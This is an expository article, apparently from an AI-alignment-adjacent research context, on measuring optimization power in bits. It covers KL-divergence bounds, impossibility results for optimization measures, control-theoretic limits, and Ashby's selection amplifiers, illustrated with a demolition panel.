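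The tenfold charge makes no difference here either. Multiplying every utility by ten does not change how distributions rank, so a reliable operator still scores 3 bits. The larger charge can raise the score only if the default includes both sizes. Suppose the default is a blind press with a coin toss to choose the old or new charge, which gives sixteen equally likely outcomes. A guaranteed hit on building 5 with the new charge then scores 4 bits by Garrabrant's method (with the default as the second argument). The same hit with the old charge scores about 0.01 bits, because raising the chance of a new-charge hit from 6.3% to 9.4% would give the same expected utility. Yudkowsky's measure gives 4 and 3 bits, and the gap would still be one bit if the new charge cleared a thousand times as much ground.

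### The impossibility result

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then asked what any good measure should satisfy. Their measure takes three inputs, namely the default distribution, the distribution that the action produces, and a utility function over a finite set of outcomes. It returns a number, possibly infinite. They listed seven requirements:

1. Continuity: the score is continuous in all three inputs, so small changes do not make it jump.
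2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with higher expected utility gets the higher score.
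6. Convex-linearity: if an action produces a mixture of two distributions, its score is the same mixture of their two scores.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The seventh is informal. They wanted a measure that could lead to new insights, as Shannon's measure of information did, and that does more than restate expected utility.

They prove that a measure satisfies the first six requirements exactly when it equals the expected value, under the action's distribution, of a rescaled utility function. The rescaled function must represent the same preferences, average zero under the default, and vary continuously with the default and the preferences. The score is therefore the gain in expected utility over the default, multiplied by a positive factor k that can depend on the default and the preferences but not on the action.

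The proof starts from convex-linearity, which makes the score of any action the probability-weighted average of the scores its possible outcomes would have if certain. The operator who hits building 5 nine times in ten gets nine-tenths of the score for a certain hit plus one-tenth of the score for a certain miss. The two invariance requirements make these outcome scores the same for any two utility functions that differ only in unit and zero point. By strict monotonicity, averaging the outcome scores ranks every gamble just as expected utility does. It follows from a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern that the outcome scores and the utility function can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The fourth requirement, that the default score zero, fixes the constant. Conversely, checking the six requirements one at a time shows that any such rescaled utility meets them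 all.

The utility function on which all outcomes are equally good has to be left out, because including it would violate continuity. If an action raises expected utility and all the utilities are shrunk steadily towards zero, the second requirement keeps the action's score at the same positive value. When the utilities reach zero, all outcomes are equally good, so the fourth requirement makes the score drop suddenly to zero.

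So this is an impossibility result only if one agrees that rescaled expected utility is uninteresting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called it only "moderately strong evidence" against meeting all seven requirements, because some subtle choice of the factor k might still be illuminating. A simple choice is to divide by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The operator's score is then 0.875 with both the old charge (875/1,000) and the new one (8,750/10,000).

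Every measure discussed so far gives up at least one requirement:

- Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth. If the developer slowly comes to like site 4 as much as site 5, the score for hitting 5 drops from 3 bits to 2 at the moment they tie. A blind press averages 0.375 bits although it gains nothing. And with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, a coin toss between the worst and the best earns 0.79 bits against 0.58 for a certain 3, although its expected utility is only 2.
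- Garrabrant's proposal gives up convex-linearity, so it gives a score for a whole distribution but no separate score for each outcome.
- Alex Altair, another researcher in the field, had tentatively suggested in 2012 a rate of improvement divided by the current expected utility. The panel's equivalent is 875/125 = 7 for the old charge and also 7 for the new one, but the figure changes if somebody sets the zero of utility elsewhere.
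- The plain gain in expected utility gives up invariance under scaling.

Of these measures, only the plain gain grows with the charge. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews work by John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average length of the message needed to describe the outcome, given a suitable code. This suggests a measure of optimization in bits that also reflects the size of the effect, but each extra bit is one extra unit of utility, so the result depends on the unit chosen. The operator's 875 square metres would count as 875 bits, or as 0.0875 bits if the same area were measured in hectares.

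Scaling invariance therefore keeps the larger charge from affecting the score, and it is desirable because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Without it, the score reflects the size of the charge but hardly changes with the number of switches to choose from. With the old charge, the operator gains 875 square metres over a blind press when there are eight switches, 998.75 when there are eight hundred, and 999.999 when there are a million. Yudkowsky's measure gives 3, 9.6 and 19.9 bits for the same three panels.

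A single number that rises with both the bits and the area cleared is still possible under the theorem. One such number is their product, which is 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 for the operator with the old charge. But a panel with only two switches and charges that clear 3,000 square metres each would also score 1 × 3,000 = 3,000, so nobody could tell from the product alone whether the choice or the explosive had changed.

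## How much choice can pass through an amplifier

Making the charge ten times larger left the operator's 3 bits of KL divergence unchanged. In 2022 John Wentworth proved that no amplifier could have increased it. If the actual and reference cases differ only in the selector, the divergence at any later stage is no larger than at the selector's output.

### The proof

The theorem treats a process as a chain of stages, each of which depends only on the one before. On the panel, the chain runs from the switch the operator presses to the current in the cable, the charge that explodes and the building that falls. Each stage has two probability distributions, one for an operator who wants building 5 and one for somebody who presses blindly. The theorem assumes that everything after the press works the same way for both people. For example, if a cable fails one time in ten for one of them, it fails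 one time in ten for the other.

The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence of two variables together equals the divergence of one, plus the average divergence left in the other when the first is known. Either variable can go first, so there are two ways to split the same total.

1. Start with the switch. The total is the divergence of the switch, plus the average divergence of the building given the switch.
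2. That second term is zero, because a given switch brings down each building with the same probability whoever presses it. So the total is just the divergence of the switch.
3. Now start with the building. The same total is the divergence of the building, plus the average divergence of the switch given the building.
4. KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least the divergence of the building.
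5. The divergence of the switch is therefore at least as large as the divergence of the building. The same argument works for every later pair of stages.

The steps also show that any loss exactly equals the average divergence of the switch given the building. This divergence measures how much the operator's choice among switches that lead to the same result differs from a blind press.

### Different ways to wire the panel

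On the ordinary panel, the outcome preserves all 3 bits of the operator's choice, because anyone who sees building 5 fall knows that somebody pressed switch 5.

Suppose instead that the firm has only four buildings left and connects two switches to each, so that switches 5 and 6 both bring down building 5. A blind press brings down building 5 one time in four, so the operator's certain hit counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The operator's press is still 3 bits from a blind one. The extra bit is the choice of switch 5 over switch 6, which has no effect on the building. If the operator tossed a coin to choose between the two switches, the press would be only 2 bits from a blind one, and both bits would reach the building.

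Faulty cables lose bits in another way. Suppose a cable fires the right charge nine times in ten and otherwise fires one of the other seven at random.

| Wiring | Bits at the switch | Bits at the building |
|---|---|---|
| One switch to each of eight buildings | 3 | 3 |
| Two switches to each of four buildings | 3 | 2 |
| All eight switches to one building | 3 | 0 |
| Eight buildings, one faulty link | 3 | 2.25 |
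| Eight buildings, two such faulty links in a row | 3 | 1.77 |

The size of the charge does not appear in this table. A falling building might also break four hundred windows and stop the trams, but the windows and trams together carry at most 3 bits, because they depend on the operator only through the switch. This kind of power amplifier enlarges the effect without adding any choice. The same limit applies if the next stage is instead a superintelligence started by a few lines of code, as in one reader's example.

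### Which reference?

Another reader illustrated the theorem with an online game that accepts about 10,000 key signals per second, each either on or off. An hour of play contains 36 million signals, so any outcome that a perfect player can guarantee within the hour must have a chance of at least 1 in 2³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ if the signals are random.

This reasoning assumes that the reference is a random sequence of keys. Others objected that an idle player does not press random keys. When a player walks away, the game receives a long string of zeros, and against that reference any key press scores infinitely many bits, just as any press does against an untouched panel. The theorem still holds, but its upper limit is then infinite and doesn't constrain anything.

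The objector also thought that the random reference made the theorem trivial, which is partly right. A blind presser chooses each switch one time in eight, so the operator can press a given switch at most eight times as often. An accident that follows one blind press in a thousand can therefore follow at most eight in a thousand of the operator's presses. The theorem by itself gives a weaker limit, since 3 bits of divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to about 40%. However, the theorem adds an account of each stage, such as the 0.75 bits lost in a faulty cable.

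When the objector asked what a useful reference would be, another commenter suggested comparing the player with an "instinctual" one, perhaps a statistical model of the keys that players habitually press. For the panel, the firm's records might show that bored operators press switch 5 one time in four. Against that reference, a deliberate press of switch 5 counts as 2 bits, and at most 2 bits can reach the building. The theorem's usefulness depends on finding a reference like this, and the proof doesn't show how to choose one.

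### A form of the second law

One commenter pointed out that the inequality was already in a standard textbook on information theory, as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If a process has a fixed number of possible states and the reference makes them all equally likely at every stage, the KL divergence is the largest possible entropy minus the actual entropy. Entropy here means the average number of bits needed to identify the state. Since the divergence cannot increase, the entropy cannot decrease.

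In the faulty-cable example, eight equally likely buildings have 3 bits of entropy, while the operator's press has none because it is always switch 5. The entropy rises to 0.75 bits after one faulty link and 1.23 after two, and the divergence from the uniform distribution falls from 3 bits to 2.25 and then to 1.77.

The commenter also had several reservations, including one about the order of the stages, because some arrows in Wentworth's picture ran backwards. Wentworth doubted that this mattered, but the panel with paired switches suggests that it does. The current in the cable from switch 5 carries 3 bits and the building carries 2. Listing the building before the current makes the divergence seem to rise from 2 bits to 3. The inequality is guaranteed to hold only when each stage comes after the ones that cause it.

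Another reservation was that KL divergence can be large even when the distribution has not narrowed. Suppose the temperature of a room follows a bell curve centered on 18 °C with a standard deviation of one degree, and a heater moves the whole curve to 25 °C. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is about 35 bits, although the temperature is no easier to predict than before. If the reference distribution makes every state equally likely, the divergence measures only narrowing.

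### The password

A selector may also be able to observe before acting. Wentworth conjectured that observing n extra bits lets a system perform at most n extra bits of optimization. To make this precise, he imagined giving the system a random goal and having it act to maximize the mutual information between the goal and the outcome. Mutual information here measures how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

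A small example fits the conjecture. A panel has two switches, two buildings and a hidden relay that is equally likely to be in either of two positions. In one position, each switch brings down the building with its own number. In the other, the connections are crossed. An operator who can't see the relay brings down each building half the time, whichever switch they press, so the outcome is independent of their goal. An operator who looks at the relay can bring down the intended building every time, so one bit of observation adds one bit of control.

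Other examples contradict the conjecture. Suppose a sender transmits a thousand-bit number, and it arrives only if its parity (odd or even) matches a hidden bit. Otherwise the receiver gets zero. A sender who doesn't know the hidden bit loses about half the messages and conveys about 500 bits per message on average. A sender who knows it can choose only numbers with the matching parity and convey about 999 bits, so observing one bit nearly doubles the total.

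Wentworth's final counterexample was much more extreme. A channel can carry a million bits, but it outputs zero unless the sender supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who guesses succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so guessing conveys about 1,000,000 ÷ 2⁵⁰ bits on average, or roughly a billionth of a bit. A sender who has observed the password's 50 bits conveys about a million. Wentworth guessed, but did not prove, that an observed bit can at most roughly double the control, with a small extra allowance for cases like the relay, where it turns zero bits into one.

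### Why the theorem doesn't cover a key

The bits are easier to follow with a smaller lock. Suppose the eight-switch panel has a keypad with four possible codes, and the firm draws a new code at random every morning. The switches do nothing if the code is wrong. The reference is somebody who types a random code and then presses a random switch.

| | Operator guesses the code, then presses 5 | Operator knows the code, then presses 5 |
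|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the operator's actions (bits) | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual information between typed code and correct code (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| KL divergence at the building (bits) | 0.75 | 5 |
| Mutual information between goal and outcome, if the target varies (bits) | 0.75 | 3 |

Over many mornings, an operator who knows the code types each of the four codes equally often, just as a guesser does. The two can't be told apart by their keystrokes alone, and the keystrokes of both diverge from a blind presser's by 3 bits. But a blind presser brings down building 5 only one time in 32, while the operator who knows the code does it every time, a divergence of 5 bits. The divergence has risen from 3 bits at the keystrokes to 5 at the building, which Wentworth's theorem seemed to rule out.

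The theorem requires that a given action lead to each outcome with the same probability in both cases. That premise fails here because the informed operator's action depends on the correct code, which also affects the outcome. When a blind presser types code 2 and presses switch 5, building 5 falls one time in four. When the operator who knows the code does the same, it always falls, because this operator types code 2 only on mornings when code 2 is correct.

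We can repair the argument by treating the correct code and the action together as the first stage. Given both, the probability of each outcome doesn't depend on who is at the panel. The divergence of this combined stage is 5 bits, 3 from the actions and 2 from the mutual information between the typed code and the correct code, so at most 5 bits can reach the building.

The same repair explains the million-bit gain. A sender with one definite message and a guessed password is a million bits from random typing, so the theorem allows up to a million bits at the output. Because of the lock, only about a billionth of a bit reaches the output. Knowing the password raises the limit by only 50 bits, to 1,000,050, but it also stops the loss of the million bits the sender was already supplying in the message. For the same reason, the gain can exceed the size of the key only if there is more choice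 behind the lock than in the key. With a four-digit code (about 13 bits), the gain on the eight-switch panel would be only 3 bits of control.

### Touchette and Lloyd's limit

An older theorem about control seems to forbid such large gains. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, called feedback "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit that a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one additional bit. They distinguished open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, from closed-loop control, which uses a measurement. A hand brake is open-loop because it does the same thing whatever the car is doing. A thermostat is closed-loop. Their limit is

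entropy reduction with feedback ≤ greatest entropy reduction without feedback + information gathered,

where the information gathered is the mutual information between the controller's state and the system's initial state.

Their main example is a single bit that starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, which the controller can either leave alone or flip. Neither action by itself makes the bit more predictable. A controller that first measures the bit can flip it only when it is 1, so the bit always ends as 0. This controller gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it provides only about 0.53 bits of information, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

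Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives another proof. Once the sensor has given a reading, the controller acts like an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of initial states. For each reading, it can therefore reduce the remaining entropy by no more than an open-loop controller could at best. Averaging over the readings gives a lower limit on the final entropy for somebody who knows the reading. For somebody who doesn't, the final entropy is the same or higher. The measurement reduced the entropy of the initial state by the mutual information, so the total reduction is at most the greatest open-loop reduction plus that information.

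The greatest open-loop reduction must be taken over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one, because a reading may leave the controller with a distribution that is easier to narrow. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults. Lever A clears faults 1 and 2, and lever B clears faults 3 and 4. An engineer who pulls lever A without looking lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. An engineer who knows which pair the fault belongs to clears it every time and lowers the entropy to zero. One bit of observation has therefore increased the reduction by 1.5 bits, from 0.5 to 2. This is within the limit because lever A can remove more entropy from a different starting distribution. If fault 1, fault 2 and no fault are equally likely, pulling lever A removes 1.58 bits without any observation. Adding the one bit of observation gives a limit of 2.58 bits.

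Controllers can also waste the information they gather. Touchette and Lloyd analysed one that measures an error and then subtracts the measured amount. If the measurement noise is as large as the original error, the sensor gathers half a bit, but the correction replaces the old error with an equally large new one, so the entropy doesn't fall. Subtracting only half the measured amount would achieve the full half-bit reduction. In a chaotic system, where every available action spreads nearby states apart, a controller has to keep gathering information just to stop the entropy from rising.

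Like KL divergence, entropy reduction ignores preferences, so a controller that reliably sets the single bit to the wrong value scores as well as one that sets it to the right value. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions. One such function is squared distance from a target, which depends on the state the user wants.

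### Why the two results agree

The password case measures something different from Touchette and Lloyd's limit, which applies to reductions in entropy. A sender who types without knowing the password almost certainly leaves the channel's output at zero, so the output's entropy is already less than a ten-trillionth of a bit. Knowing the password can reduce it by no more than that, far less than the 50 bits the limit allows.

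The password lets the sender choose any of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ messages as the output, which would otherwise nearly always be zero whatever the sender wanted. Someone who knows the sender's goal can predict the chosen message as well as they could have predicted the zero. The mutual information between goal and outcome is the entropy of the outcome over all goals, minus the average entropy once the goal is known. The password raises the first quantity from almost nothing to a million bits and leaves the second near zero.

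The panel with the keypad works the same way. If nobody can open it, an onlooker can predict perfectly that all eight buildings will be standing tonight. If the operator has the code and wants building 5 down, an onlooker who knows this can predict the result just as well. Entropy is therefore the same for a panel that nobody can use and one that always produces the result its operator wants. In the relay example the two measures agree, because an operator who can't see the relay is uncertain of the outcome.

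### What a lock costs in a reversible world

Wentworth's channel discards the message whenever the password is wrong, and the laws of physics, at the microscopic level, do not destroy information. The pseudonymous writer dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, set out to disprove the counterexample by building a lock without this feature. The model world is a single string of bits that changes by a fixed, reversible rule, so that one could always recover an earlier state from a later one. It has several regions:

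- The action region holds bits that the agent can set at the start.
- The observation region holds bits that the agent can't change but knows exactly.
- The target region is where the agent wants certain bits to appear.
- Two fuel regions start out full of 0s and full of 1s.

The simplest lock compares a key bit with a lock bit and, if they match, moves a message bit into the target region. Copying the message bit would erase what the target held, so the lock has to swap the two. It can do this with three Fredkin gates, each of which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1.

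One fuel bit starts at 0 and another starts at 1. The first gate swaps them if the key bit is 1, and the second gate swaps them if the lock bit is 1. If the key and lock bits match, the fuel bits have swapped either twice or not at all, so the second fuel bit is still 1. If the key and lock bits differ, the fuel bits have swapped once, so the second fuel bit is 0. The third gate uses the second fuel bit to decide whether to swap the message bit into the target.

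Afterwards the fuel bits record whether the key matched. They are no longer reliably 0 and 1, so the agent cannot use them for another comparison. dr s compared this to burning fuel, which is also reversible in principle but looks irreversible to anyone who can't follow every molecule. The whole string has the same entropy as before, but the fuel regions are less orderly. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* makes the general point that under reversible physics an optimizer can lower the entropy of one part of the world only if the entropy of the rest rises to make up the difference.

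The amount of fuel depends on which gates the world's laws provide. A four-bit gate that compares and swaps in one step would need none. The agent also has to know the laws, which can take more bits than the key. Naming one position in a string of four million bits takes 22 bits. A program of three Fredkin gates names nine positions, so the agent needs 198 bits to know a program that controls one message bit. With the four-bit gate, the agent would need 88 million bits for a lock on a million-bit message if it had to learn each swap separately. But the swaps follow a regular pattern, and a short loop describes them all in about 108 bits. Real physical laws are similarly regular, so people can use them without knowing much.

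If the agent doesn't know some of the laws, its plans gradually become less reliable. Suppose the string has N bits and the agent doesn't know a fraction u of the gates. Each unknown gate might change a bit that the plan relies on, so the number of reliable bits after t steps is proportional to e^(−ut/N). In the four-million-bit world, if one gate in ten is unknown, about 37% of the bits that were reliable at the start are still reliable after 40 million steps.

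dr s concluded that even in a reversible world there is no limit on how much optimization a single observed bit can unlock. The constraints are practical ones. A commenter replied that somebody who steals the 40-bit login of a powerful player in an online game doesn't really get a thousand bits of optimization from 40, because the thief already has to know how the game works. dr s agreed that the rules and the password together, written out in full, always take more bits than the optimization they allow. But a thief doesn't know the game's source code, only a much shorter description of how to play, so dr s doubted that this was a strict theorem. A few bits of knowledge can unlock many bits of optimization, in dr s's view, "only as long as the world is already set up" for it.

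## Machines that amplify selection itself

A password can unlock a million bits only if somebody has already built the lock. Ashby's 1956 paper *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, argues that people could make such arrangements on purpose, so that a small choice by a person would lead to a much larger choice by a machine. He claimed that solving a problem means selecting from a set, and that selection can pass through two stages as the stoker's power does.

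### Problems as selections

Ashby starts with a child who, while doodling, might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. The equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so selecting this one takes about 73 bits. Ashby calculated that if one codes each molecule's left and right turns as 0s and 1s, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation by chance more than a hundred thousand times a second.

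A child who doodles cos²x + sin²x = 1 isn't doing mathematics, because the child would just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2. A child who learns some mathematics stops writing the wrong versions and so produces less. Ashby thinks people admire geniuses for the wrong thing, since new ideas are easy to generate and the hard part is throwing out the bad ones.

He thought the same was true of intelligence tests. In one, a child sees a toy car, a dog and a shoe, the tester covers the dog, and the child has to pick the right word for the hidden object. Social problems also fit if the task is to find a workable arrangement among the possible ones. The description works best when people can recognise a right answer when they see it, which is easier for equations than for economic problems.

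### Choosing what does the choosing

A gardener can use a sieve to get the stones out of soil instead of picking them out by hand. If he owns four sieves with different meshes, choosing one is a 2-bit selection. The sieve then sorts every lump in the heap, making up to ten thousand one-bit selections if there are ten thousand lumps.

Ashby's personnel manager is a similar case. If the directors choose the manager from 16 candidates, they make a 4-bit selection. If the manager then fills 200 posts from 50 applicants each, those selections total about 1,130 bits.

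In a third example, which Ashby quantified himself, he wants to telephone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Deciding on Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then selects the same plumber by finding Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000).

The amount of selection depends on what the selector could have picked instead. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* includes an exercise on how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, choosing all the intensities takes about 49,800 bits of selection. If the Queen picks the stamp from three submitted designs, her choice takes about 1.6 bits. Both figures are right, because they measure different acts of selection that end in the same stamp.

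The secretary's 15.6 bits don't contradict Wentworth's theorem. If the actual and reference cases differ only in which plumber the employer chooses, the number that the secretary finds carries just one bit. The larger figure compares it with a number picked at random, which takes away the directory too. (How to divide the 15.6 bits between employer and secretary is a separate question.)

### Selection by equilibrium

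Selectors such as sieves and secretaries already exist, but for a problem that nobody can solve, somebody has to build the part that does the main selecting. Ashby imagined people who want an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. They build a machine that receives measurements from the economy and can change conditions in it.

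1. While any of the three conditions fails, the machine keeps making random changes.
2. When all three hold, the machine stops.
3. If the economy then drifts out of that state by itself, the machine starts again.
4. The two together can therefore come to rest only in a state that meets the conditions and lasts.

Ashby called this a power of veto. The designers specify the three conditions and the connections, and the machine rejects states until it reaches a suitable one. The designers never have to describe the economy they end up with.

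His proof covers only the case in which the process settles. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* mentions that the system could become trapped among bad states, though the designer can make this unlikely by giving the machine many states and routes between them. The machine also enforces only the conditions on its list. A government could meet the first one by conscripting everybody who was out of work, and the machine would not reject that.

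Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat, and described it in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turns from the centre, the more current its unit sends to the other three, and these currents push the other magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of the connections, a disturbed magnet either returns to the centre or swings away faster and faster. At about 45 degrees a relay closes, and a stepping switch changes the connections to new values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back.

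Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, though *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* puts the number at about 300,000. In the runs Ashby recorded, the homeostat tried very few of the available settings. In one run with a single unit, he made the unit unstable by reversing a connection, and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked.

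How much the homeostat selects therefore depends on the fraction of its settings that work, not on how many it has. A single unit becomes stable at any negative setting. If half the settings are negative, finding one is a one-bit selection, even though the switch has 25 positions. The full machine would select 18.6 bits only if exactly one of its 390,625 combinations were stable.

More impressively, the homeostat coped with changes Ashby had not planned for. After finishing the machine, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, so the new settings had depended on it.

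Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot, supposing each was connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round. The ordinary automatic pilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed, but the homeostat would do so only until its switches began to step. He estimated that a stable system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments, but that the designer of one built like the homeostat has to specify only about six things.

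### What the designer did not choose

Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. He replied that the designer and the machine select from different sets. For the homeostat, he had chosen the condition that the magnets should rest at the centre, without foreseeing which combinations of settings would achieve it.

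A critic could answer that the trial settings also came from the designer, who put the random numbers into the machine. Ashby's solution was to connect the machine to an outside source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube. The machine then only opens or closes that connection, depending on whether the condition holds.

Random variation alone can't explain why the result is good. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby wrote that people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. In the homeostat, this information comes from the magnets, whose runaways show that a setting has failed. Suppose one setting in four is stable. Each runaway provides log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, and a success provides 2 bits. Finding a stable setting takes four trials on average, so the machine receives about 3.2 bits to make a 2-bit selection.

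Ashby had addressed the same objection in 1952 in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* According to the editor's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. A famous argument for the existence of God assumes that it can't. Ashby answered that it can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the combination of its builder and the environment that supplied the information. The editor also notes that artificial intelligence programs commonly use selection of this kind.

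Krippendorff's entry *Intelligence Amplification*, on the website Principia Cybernetica, distinguishes two kinds of chess program. A program whose programmer lists every good move can be no better than the programmer. One that works out more alternatives, remembers which ones succeeded and decides faster than the programmer could may become better. Even then, Krippendorff writes, the intelligence being amplified comes from people, who choose the criterion and build the machine.

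The extra selection has to come from somewhere, as the critic says, but it doesn't have to come from the designer. "Amplifier" may therefore not be the right word, and Ashby himself seems to have hesitated over it. In ashby.info's *Amplifier*, an index to his private journal, a 1953 summary reads "The homeostat does not amplify", but according to one from 1954, it does. According to a 1952 summary, people want a "selection-supplementer" rather than a device that multiplies selection.

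### How long the search takes

A machine that can outdo its designer is useless if it takes longer than the age of the universe to find an answer. Suppose an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations at one per second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years, and testing a million every microsecond would still take more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years.

If the machine can settle each component separately, it needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. In the same way, a safe with a thousand dials is much easier to open if each dial clicks at its correct number than if nothing happens until every dial is right. Ashby also gave a lower limit, the time needed to write the answer in binary. The answer here has about 6,644 binary digits, which take less than two hours to write at one per second, but reaching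 that limit requires questions that each halve the remaining possibilities.

His other example was a chess position with ten men on each side and about six possible moves for each man. To find White's best next two moves, he counted about 6⁴⁰ possibilities. A machine testing a million per second would need nearly a billion billion years to try them all. This count is far too high because it has every man moving at every turn. Players move one man at a time, so there are about 60⁴ sequences, or 13 million, and the same machine would take 13 seconds. Ashby had warned that such estimates are too high.

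He suggested several ways to shorten a search. One is to search in a model of the thing instead of the thing itself. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. Another is to use continuity. If small changes to a wing make small changes to its strength and weight, an aircraft designer can move steadily towards the best shape without testing every one.

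The greatest saving comes from systems whose parts hardly affect each other. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows how common these are by imagining a world without them, where turning a page might change the lights or move the table. Economies are a harder case. Ashby's sample questions for his machine were the best ratio of coal to oil production, how much to invest in heavy industry, and how much more skilled workers should earn than unskilled ones, and the answers could easily depend on each other. He wrote that there was "reason to believe" that social and economic systems often break into separate parts for a time, but that nobody had explored the question adequately. If the parts of a problem interact closely and no fast model of it exists, the objection about search time still holds.

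### Regulation in stages

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives a theorem, the law of requisite variety, that seems to forbid this kind of amplification. Variety here is the number of distinct states something can take, usually measured in bits. The law concerns a regulator, which is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady against disturbances.

One of his examples is a press photographer with twenty subjects, each needing a different exposure. To give every negative the same density, the camera must have at least twenty settings. Suppose it has only five. At any one setting, the twenty subjects produce twenty different densities, so two subjects can come out alike only if the photographer changes the setting between them. Each density can therefore cover at most five subjects, and at least four densities remain. In bits,

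variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses,

which here is log₂ 20 − log₂ 5 = 2 bits. The formula assumes, as in this example, that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same. Ashby's summary was that "only variety can destroy variety".

A person with few possible responses therefore can't offset many disturbances directly, but may be able to build something that can. Ashby considered a water bath whose temperature needs correcting a hundred times a day, either up or down. Over a year, this takes 36,500 one-bit selections. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the maker gets 36,500 bits of correct selection in return, a gain of about 36.

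The law still holds, because the thermostat makes all 36,500 responses itself, using information from the water that its maker never sees. Similarly, twenty men might be unable to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by hand, but could do it by maintaining air conditioners. Each conditioner responds to the air in its own room, so the mechanics don't need to know how warm any room is.

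Ashby thought mammals had long been doing this. A mammal's genes can specify only a limited amount of behaviour, so the genes build some basic regulators in the embryo's brain. After birth, these use information from the environment to develop a much larger regulator in the cerebral cortex.

The total selection made over any number of stages can't exceed the sum of what each stage contributes. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes about 5.7 bits. Someone who makes a 2-bit selection and then a 3-bit one still needs another 0.7 bits, whatever method or machine they use. Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety rules out simple magnification, just as the conservation of energy does, but allows a regulator to draw on another source.

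### Selection amplifiers and power amplifiers

A selection amplifier draws on information, such as the numbers in a directory or the temperature of a water bath, as a power amplifier draws on a supply of energy. Some devices draw on both, like a heating system in which a thermostat selects when the boiler should run and the boiler supplies the heat.

The two differ in how much the user leaves open. Once the operator has pressed switch 5, only building 5 can fall. After the employer says "Green", the secretary could still dial any of 50,000 numbers, and she finds the right one only by using the directory. They fail differently for the same reason. A charge that is too weak leaves building 5 half standing, whereas a secretary who misreads a line calls the wrong person.

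A larger charge adds nothing to the operator's 3 bits. But if the telephone directory doubles to 100,000 numbers, the secretary's selection rises from 15.6 bits to 16.6, even though the employer still chooses between two plumbers.

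## Dividing the credit between the parts

When Green's telephone rings, the call has reached one of 50,000 numbers, a selection of 15.6 bits. The employer chose Green and the secretary found his number, which raises the question of how many of those bits to credit to each. The same question arises at the demolition panel, where the operator chose building 5 and the explosive brought it down. Several rules for dividing the credit look reasonable, but they disagree. One gives the operator more credit than the explosive, and another gives the operator less.

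### Efficiency

One way to distinguish intelligence from wealth is to divide the bits of optimization by the resources used, as Yudkowsky suggested. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds a second condition. A program that can only play chess isn't cross-domain. Money is useful in almost any domain, so the efficiency condition is needed to distinguish the rich from the clever. One reader called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys an iPhone benefits from its engineers' ability without having any of it.

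Dividing bits of selection by lines read works best when two selectors do the same job. Suppose one secretary looks for Green by reading the directory from the first line. Another opens it in the middle, sees whether Green comes before or after that page, and keeps halving what is left. Both make a 15.6-bit selection, but the first reads about 25,000 lines on average and the second at most 16. The first therefore gets roughly 0.0006 bits per line, and the second gets nearly one.

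The result at the panel is odd. Suppose the new charge holds ten times as much explosive as the old one and releases two billion joules instead of two hundred million. The operator makes a 3-bit selection either way, but the score falls from 0.015 bits per million joules to 0.0015 because of someone else's decision to use more explosive. If the only resource counted is the work of pressing the switch, the score doesn't change.

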